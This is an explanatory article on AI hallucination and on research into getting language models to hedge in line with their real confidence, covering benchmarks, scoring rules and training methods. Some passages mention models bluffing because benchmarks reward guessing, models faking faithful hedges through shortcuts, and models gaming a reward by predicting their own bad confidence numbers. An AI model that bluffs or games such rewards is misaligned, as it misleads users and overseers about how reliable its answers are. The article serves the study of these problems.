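$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

This formula excludes right answers. Carbon's rate of 11% therefore means that when Carbon didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 11% of the time and otherwise declined or was partly right. It doesn't mean that 11% of all its answers were wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, ignoring partly correct answers. Accuracy for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 comes from its overall score of 48.

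| Model | Right, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

How many right answers Carbon gives up to avoid errors depends on how many questions it would get right if it had to answer them all, which these figures don't include. If it would get 68% right, the highest accuracy of any model on the test, it gives 85% of the right answers it could give and 14% of the wrong ones, so the utility tax is 15%. If we treat the choice to answer or decline as a confidence score with two values, the AUROC is (1 + 0.85 − 0.14)/2, or about 0.85. If Carbon would get 75% right, the tax would be 23% and the AUROC about 0.79. A finer-grained score that led to the same choices would probably have a higher AUROC.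 On these assumptions, Carbon is near or above the top of the range that Yona and colleagues reported.

So the tax is probably lower than the simulation suggests, but it isn't zero. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon's accuracy on the original version of the test was 50%, 5 points below the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon is generally the stronger model, so its lower accuracy is unlikely to come from less knowledge. It probably declined some questions it could have answered.

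Two earlier Gemini models are evidence against the claim that progress comes mainly from knowing more. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy went from 56% to 55%, according to Artificial Analysis. The newer model therefore gave about 17 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer per 100 questions, which greater knowledge can't explain. Other developers have moved less in this direction. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both still have a hallucination rate of 50%.

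### What is a hedged answer worth?

Yona and colleagues propose using "hallucination" only for confident errors. A wrong answer with a suitable hedge would then count as a hypothesis for the user to consider. Changing the definition doesn't remove any errors, so the proposal depends on hedges making errors less harmful.

Their main example is a set of answers in which a model has 60% confidence. If its confidence is calibrated, 60% of the answers are correct. Because the model can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, it can avoid the wrong 40% only by declining every question in the set. If it can hedge instead, it can give all the answers with a warning that they may be wrong.

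The example assumes calibration, which faithful uncertainty doesn't guarantee. If answers the model repeats 60% of the time are right only 30% of the time, a faithful hedge leads readers to expect twice as many correct answers as they get. Readers could learn to discount the hedges, as long as more consistent answers are right more often. Yona and colleagues write that users can act on a faithful hedge whether or not the model is right, but that is true only if the model's confidence tends to be higher when it is right. Even a moderately informative hedge is useful, though, while eliminating errors requires the model to separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

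Hedging also lets the reader decide how much risk to accept. An answer that is 60% likely to be right is useful to someone looking for a lead to check. But someone who needs a drug dose and can't check it has to ignore such answers, including the correct ones, just as if a more cautious model had withheld them. Hedging can't help when a model is confident and wrong. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes" and say only more knowledge can fix them.

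### Can a model read its own confidence?

A model has to hedge in the same response as its answer, but Yona and colleagues measured its confidence by sampling 20 more answers. They consider the task feasible in principle because the model's weights determine what those samples would look like, though that doesn't make the information easy to access while answering. If the answer is a single token, the model has already computed the probabilities of the alternatives. If the answer could be worded in many ways, the model would have to add up the probabilities of those wordings. If the model reasons at length first, its confidence also depends on chains of reasoning it hasn't written, which is why Geiger needed reruns to estimate where a model's reasoning might lead.

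There is some evidence that models have partial access to their confidence. Yona and colleagues cite research that found neurons involved in regulating confidence, and studies in which reasoning models expressed it better. In the experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the best confidence score was higher for the right answer than for the wrong one in 62% of pairs, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

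Yona and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to imitate faithful hedging with a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure. It would then score well without using its internal confidence. They call for causal tests to rule this out. In one existing method, researchers alter a model's internal state and check whether it reports the change.

### Objections from users, probes and search

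The 2026 paper answers several objections, including that work on hedging would take effort away from making models more accurate. Yona and colleagues reply that the two goals complement each other and that developers already have strong reasons to pursue accuracy. They add that some newer areas, such as questions about images, still have plenty of room for ordinary improvement.

Another objection is that users prefer confident answers, and that constant hedging makes a model seem incompetent. Yona and colleagues reply that they aren't asking for hedges in creative work, and that in a long response the model can flag a single uncertain date or line of code. This would mean fewer hedges, but it doesn't address users' preference for confidence. If people rate a confident answer to a factual question above a hedged one, developers who train on those ratings still have a reason to remove the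 hedge.

Some researchers think that models already contain a hidden signal of what is true, and that better probes (tools for reading a model's internal state) will find it. Yona and colleagues doubt that one such signal covers every obscure fact. They note that existing probes work poorly outside the settings they were built for, and cite an experiment in which training taught models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules but not to hallucinations. This evidence covers only the methods tried so far, and they present the limit as a conjecture. Carbon's results suggest that models can do better than they did with those methods, whatever the means.

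The remaining objection is that web search makes self-knowledge unnecessary. In her keynote, Yona quoted the AI researcher Jason Wei, who thought the idea of models judging their own confidence was correct but had seen little progress on it in two years. He thought it was much better to improve accuracy by "allowing language models to browse the internet".

Yona and colleagues reply that search gives a model access to facts but doesn't determine when the model should search or whether it should rely on the results. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools, needs an estimate of its own uncertainty for both decisions. Without one, it may search for facts it could have supplied correctly from training, or fail to search when it should. It also has no good basis for choosing between a web page and its training when the two conflict. Yona and colleagues cite several studies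 in which search agents used their tools far more than necessary.

Their point about when to search is mainly about avoiding unnecessary searches, since a system that always searched wouldn't need to decide. Their point about conflicting sources holds even for a system that always searches. But when sources conflict with its answer, a model must judge the source as well as its confidence in its own answer. In her talk, Yona listed how to measure confidence when a model uses tools as an open problem.

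### Rewarding models for declining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is for the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers therefore end up training models to bluff, and that a few specialised hallucination tests can't fix this because they can't outweigh all the other benchmarks. They repeated the case against accuracy scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

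They agree with Yona and colleagues that some facts are very hard to learn, and expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. But *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Yona and colleagues accept that abstention can eliminate errors, but the two groups disagree about whether a model that avoids errors this way is worth having.

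Better scoring can make a model use the self-knowledge it has, but doesn't by itself add to that knowledge. From Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, errors fell sharply with almost no loss of correct answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' view that models often guess when they could have declined to answer.

A scoring rule also has to set a cut-off for when a model should answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model would then give every answer in Yona's 60% example, and 40% of them would be wrong. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the cut-off rises to 90% and the model would give none of them. A hedge avoids this choice because the user gets the answer along with a warning that it may be wrong.

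At least one prominent ranking has moved in the direction Kalai and colleagues want. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the overall index and a low hallucination rate another 5%. Under these weights, a model with Carbon's results gains from an extra guess only if the guess has more than about a 58% chance of being right. If only accuracy counted, it would gain from any guess that had some chance of being right.

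### Right answers by luck

Yona had already examined how scores reward luck in *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024), which studied coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Other researchers had found that a tiny model, Pythia-160M, solved 0.27% of a set of maths problems with one attempt each, but reached 57% coverage with 10,000. Although this seemed to suggest hidden ability in small models, many attempts can turn even a very small chance of success into near certainty. A model that is right once in 200 tries has a 99% chance of at least one success in 1,000.

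The researchers compared the models with a baseline that never looks at the problem. It lists the $k$ most common answers in the benchmark's training set and gives the same list every time. They also tried a mixture that takes a few answers from the model and fills the remaining attempts from the list. To show how much the model adds, they rescaled its coverage:

$$\text{normalised coverage} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

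A model that does no better than the list gets a normalised score of 0. On 128 maths problems, every Pythia model scored below 0. The much stronger Llama-3-70B scored 0.89, with a coverage of 97% after 1,000 attempts, compared with 73% for the list. But ten answers from Llama followed by 990 from the list reached 91%, so most of Llama's advantage came from its first ten answers. On factual questions about people, places and works, the list beat repeated sampling given enough attempts.

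The comparison favours the list in one respect, because the list never repeats an answer and a model often does. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this and note that sampling methods designed for variety might do better. They also inspected ten solutions in which Pythia-12B had reached the right answer, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. In one of those nine, about two cyclists, the model got the correct answer, 5 miles, through meaningless arithmetic. Ten solutions from one weak model is a small sample, but the problem matters because developers often train models on solutions the models wrote themselves and keep those with the right final answer, which can reward bad reasoning.

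*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* later showed a related limit for systems that resample until a solution passes a check. If wrong solutions sometimes pass, more computation can't raise accuracy beyond a fixed ceiling. For example, if 10% of a model's solutions are correct, and the check passes all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, only 69% of accepted solutions are correct, however many the model tries.

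In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues apply the same concern to agents, which can also reach a right answer by luck. They want tests to penalise an agent that searches for facts it already knows, or trusts a source that contradicts those facts, even if its final answer is correct.

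## Can prompting or training make models say how sure they are?

Training can make a model more likely to state things it doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied what happens when fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a small set of examples, includes facts the model didn't learn in pre-training. They quizzed Google's PaLM 2-M repeatedly on factual questions and sorted the questions by how reliably it answered them, counting a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

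The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. They did little harm until it learned them, but then its errors on other questions rose roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm. A plausible explanation is that such examples teach a model to give answers it has no basis for.

PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and later methods for teaching models to express doubt mostly avoid this problem by building their examples from the model's own answers. But fine-tuning can lower accuracy even without new facts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on its own answers with confidence scores attached. Its average accuracy on ten datasets fell from 55% to 45%, although further training restored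 it. Another open model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost only one percentage point.

### How far do instructions get?

Prompting doesn't change the model itself. *MetaFaith*, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, including Yona, tested 16 models on 10 datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and other subjects. The models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. Without instructions about uncertainty, their average cMFG scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Four short prompts asked for hedges in different ways, and none was consistently best. Even with the best prompt for each dataset, the averages reached only 0.50 to 0.62.

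The researchers then tried 12 more elaborate strategies on five of the models. For example, they promised rewards for faithful hedging or asked the model to imagine itself as a light bulb that dims when unsure. No strategy raised a model's average score by more than 0.08. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was shy and bashful lowered its score from 0.59 to 0.55.

Some scores in the study are too low to be credible. For an answer that makes one claim with confidence $v$, the gap between decisiveness and confidence can't exceed the larger of $v$ and $1-v$. Even a model that always chose the worst possible wording would therefore have a cMFG of about 0.25 if every confidence band contained answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on one dataset under all five basic conditions, probably because most bands were empty and counted as zero.

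The same problem affects the study's most striking result, that two methods designed for calibration in the usual, factual sense lowered models' scores. Fact-and-Reflection prompts a model to list relevant facts and reason about them before answering. Shifting Attention to Relevance estimates confidence from token probabilities, giving more weight to the words that matter most. Four models scored 0.51 to 0.62 with a simple hedging prompt alone. Adding Fact-and-Reflection lowered the scores to between 0.17 and 0.29, and adding Shifting Attention to Relevance lowered them to between 0.10 and 0.17.

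Liu and colleagues concluded that these methods harm faithful expression. But Shifting Attention to Relevance measures confidence without rewriting answers, and all its scores are below the 0.25 minimum. These low scores may reflect a narrow range of confidence scores more than any harm to the wording. Temperature scaling, a simpler way of adjusting confidence scores, had mixed effects and sometimes raised cMFG.

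### MetaFaith's prompts

MetaFaith is a recipe for writing better prompts. A master prompt asks a strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the experiments, to write ten system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The master prompt includes one of three strategies:

- Have the model reflect on its confidence before it answers.
- Tell the model that it has high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning that it can accurately detect its own uncertainty.
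- Tell it the same thing and add a list of 17 hedges with the probabilities that people attach to them, such as 0.92 for "almost certain" and 0.51 for "about even".

The last strategy worked best. It raised the average cMFG of 14 models to between 0.63 and 0.69, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 under a simple hedging prompt. Accuracy rose for some models and fell by up to four percentage points for others. Tulu3-70B had the largest relative gain, 61%, rising from 0.39 to 0.63. However, it started at 0.14 and 0.13 on two datasets, so part of that gain may come from the fault in the measurement.

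Telling a model that it has accurate self-knowledge doesn't give it any, so Liu and colleagues tested whether those words mattered. They removed them and kept the list of hedges, using the PopQA questions:

| Model | Simple hedging prompt | List of hedges only | List and metacognitive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
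| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The metacognitive wording did help, but for three of the four models the list accounted for most of the improvement.

A model would also get the best score, 0.75, if it hedged every answer at 50%, whatever its confidence. MetaFaith's scores therefore don't show that its hedges track confidence. A correlation between decisiveness and confidence under MetaFaith's prompts could show whether they do, but the paper reports correlations only for the simpler prompts. Those correlations compare averages across datasets, not individual answers, and for 14 of the 16 models they were too weak to distinguish from zero.

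Three graduate students also compared MetaFaith's answers with answers to the simple hedging prompt. For each question, they saw three answers of each kind, so they could notice when a model's answers were inconsistent. In 83% of 120 comparisons, they preferred the way MetaFaith's answers conveyed confidence. This is some evidence that the hedges were useful, though the students worked on language models and may not judge hedges as ordinary users would.

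The scoring can also penalize a model for admitting that it doesn't know. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o-mini was asked who wrote *The New Troy*. It said that the author was uncertain, and it said much the same in nearly all of 20 further samples. The scoring gave this answer a confidence of 1 and a decisiveness of 0.35, so it counted as badly matched, even though the model had arguably done what Yona's rule requires.

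### Do models have their own scale of doubt?

A model might use hedges consistently but in an unusual way. If it said "perhaps" only when its confidence was about 0.9, a reader who knew this could still interpret the word correctly. In 2026, Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets, using each model's average confidence for each hedge.

Within one dataset, these averages were fairly stable and predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.08–0.16. On a different dataset, the error rose to 0.12–0.29. For most models, the averages also tended to be lower on datasets where the model was less accurate, so the same word meant different things on easy and hard material.

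The hedges also differed little from one another in average confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of a model's averages was typically 8% to 29% of their mean. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 8%, so if its hedges had a mean confidence of 0.8, most of them would be within about 0.06 of that. A reader could learn very little about such a model's confidence from whether it wrote "likely" or "possibly".

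Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the categories. When they left it out, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, whether there was a hedge was a more dependable signal than which hedge it was. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its ranking.

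More reasoning has not clearly solved the problem. Liu and colleagues cite the 2026 study of reasoning models by Gani and colleagues as further evidence that even frontier models have difficulty matching their words to their confidence.

### Teaching with hedged examples

In October 2025, Eikema and colleagues proposed a way to train models to express their uncertainty. They sample several of the model's answers to a question, measure how consistent they are, and add a hedge of matching strength to the answers. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to hedge without teaching it new facts. In their own tests on question answering, the method made answers more faithful and preserved accuracy.

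The method did less well when Liu and colleagues applied it to a wider range of tasks. It improved faithfulness mostly on questions like those in the training set, and the trained models still sounded too sure when their confidence was low. Accuracy across ten datasets held steady for two of the four models but fell from 55% to 38% for Qwen3-8B and from 49% to 32% for Qwen3-1.7B. The hedged sentences also followed a few templates and became repetitive in long answers.

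Fine-tuning a model to imitate fixed examples also doesn't directly teach it that some mistakes are worse than others. If the right confidence is 0.7, for example, then 0.6 is a much smaller mistake than 0.1. Reinforcement learning can teach this, because it scores the answers a model produces and makes the better ones more likely.

### Rewarding a model for judging itself

Liu and colleagues, including Yona, used reinforcement learning in a two-stage method. In the first stage, the model learns to put a confidence number after each sentence. In the second, another model turns the numbers into words.

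The researchers first fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 of its own answers to teach it the format. To choose 2,000 PopQA questions for the reinforcement learning, they then had the model answer the available training questions, hedging where it was unsure, and rate from 0 to 100 how well its wording matched its confidence. They kept the 1,000 highest-rated questions and the 1,000 lowest-rated. Training only on the highest-rated questions left the model overconfident when it should have been unsure, while training only on the lowest-rated ones left it underconfident when it should have been sure.

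For each question, the model writes 32 answers. If $c_i$ is the number it gives sentence $i$, and $g_i$ is its intrinsic confidence in that sentence, measured by comparing sampled answers, the faithfulness reward for an answer with $N$ sentences is

$$r = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[1 - (c_i - g_i)^2\right].$$

This reward gets a weight of 12. Smaller rewards for correctness, factual calibration and the right format discourage the model from sacrificing them.

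The new element is a second judgment. The model looks at its finished answer and predicts, from 0 to 1, how well its confidence numbers match its true confidence. The researchers compare this prediction, $F_{\text{pred}}$, with $F_{\text{gold}}$, the share of sentences in which the number was within 0.10 of the measured confidence:

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2 .$$

Standard reinforcement learning of this kind reinforces an answer according to how far its total reward is above or below the average for the group. Here $f$ is the weighted faithfulness reward, $o$ is the sum of the other weighted rewards, and a bar marks the average over the 32 answers. The modified signal is

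$$A = (o - \bar{o}) + \begin{cases} (f - \bar{f})(1 + Z) & \text{if } f > \bar{f} \\ f - \bar{f} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two answers are equally faithful, with $f - \bar{f} = 0.5$ and every number close enough to count, so that $F_{\text{gold}} = 1$. The model predicts 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other, which gives $Z$ values of 0.99 and 0.51. The faithfulness part of the signal is then about 1.00 for the first and 0.76 for the second, so training reinforces the first more strongly. An answer with below-average faithfulness gets no multiplier because its faithfulness part is negative, and multiplying it would increase the penalty more when the model had predicted the answer's faithfulness more accurately. The researchers also tried using $Z$ as a separate reward, but this lets a model earn reward by giving bad confidence numbers and correctly predicting that they are bad.

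In the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the answer. It receives up to 20 hedges that people associate with roughly the right level of confidence, along with details such as the intended audience, so a developer can change the style without repeating the training. The trained model supplies only the numbers in this setup, although Qwen3-8B did the rewriting about as well.

### Did it work?

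The table gives averages over ten datasets. It uses the original cMFG so that the scores can be compared with the 0.75 that constant hedging can get.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: cMFG | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 0.52 | 31% | 0.53 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.64 | 28% | 0.51 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.69 | 31% | 0.58 | 38% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 40% | 0.47 | 59% |
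| With metacognitive feedback, in numbers | 0.82 | 41% | 0.81 | 57% |
| With metacognitive feedback, in words | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The paper's main results use the revised metric, cMFG*, and are similar for the trained models. But on all ten datasets, the Llama scores in those results for the untrained model and MetaFaith are identical to cMFG scores published in 2025, so comparisons with them may mix the two metrics.

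Scores of 0.81 to 0.84 are higher than constant hedging would normally produce, but a breakdown by confidence level is better evidence that a model's numbers move with its confidence. If a model always gives the same number, its scores in the lowest and highest confidence bands can't add up to more than about 1.1, because a number close to its confidence in one band is far from its confidence in the other. Llama, trained on the selected questions but without the self-judgment bonus, scored 0.71 and 0.90 in those bands on PopQA, a total of 1.61. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scored 0.59 and 0.98, a total of 1.57. Its numbers clearly moved with its confidence, though they were less accurate at the low end.

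The bonus seems to help, but less than the headline figure suggests. The improvement of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning comes from Qwen3-8B, whose cMFG* rose from 0.51 to 0.83. Standard training had gone badly for that model, which scored only 0.20 on one dataset, and the researchers report that such training often produced gibberish. For the other three models, the bonus raised cMFG* by about 0.07. Some of the gain might come from the extra weight on faithful answers rather than from the self-judgments. In a preliminary test, however, roughly doubling the weight of the faithfulness reward made the results worse.

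Liu and colleagues also report that the models got better at judging their own faithfulness as training went on. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because a model that always predicts a high score will be right more often as more answers become faithful.

The claim that training on PopQA alone carries over to other subjects also needs qualification, because the initial fine-tuning used 200 questions from each of the ten test datasets, with the model's measured confidence attached. Without that step, Qwen3-8B's average cMFG* was 0.69 instead of 0.83. Llama's fell by only about 0.03, so its ability to generalise depended much less on those examples.

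The small trained models scored higher on cMFG than GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.51 to 0.59 with a metacognitive prompt. None of these three frontier models had received the training, and all three now have successors. They were far more accurate than the small models, at 69% to 78%, so knowing more evidently doesn't make a model express its confidence faithfully. Nobody has shown how well the training would work on a frontier model.

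Three graduate students preferred the final wording to the fine-tuned models' wording in about 96% of comparisons, judging it on variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. Much of that advantage probably comes from the rewriting stage, which had many hedges to choose from and information about who the reader was.

### What stands in the way?

In their 2026 paper on metacognition, Yona and colleagues name several obstacles to training. One is that training labels stay fixed while a model's knowledge changes. An example that teaches a model to write "I think" before a date is right only while the model is unsure of that date. If the model later learns the date, or if the example is used to train another model that already knows it, the example teaches false doubt. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because it can measure confidence again as the model changes. But any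 later training could create a new mismatch between the model's words and its confidence.

Another possible obstacle is that post-training weakens the signals of uncertainty a model acquires in pre-training. The *MetaFaith* results don't show whether this happens. With the best simple prompts, the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.60, compared with 0.53 for the version with only pre-training. But the post-trained model may have scored higher just because it was better at following an instruction to hedge, even if its internal signals had become less informative.

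Models may also learn to hedge without detecting their own uncertainty, for example by hedging whenever they mention an obscure name. A reward for matching confidence doesn't rule this out, because a model can earn it by using any cue that predicts inconsistency. Hedging on obscure names would help little with mathematics problems, where the models trained with metacognitive feedback also scored above 0.8. But those models could still have learned which kinds of problem tend to make their answers vary, and only a causal test could rule that out.
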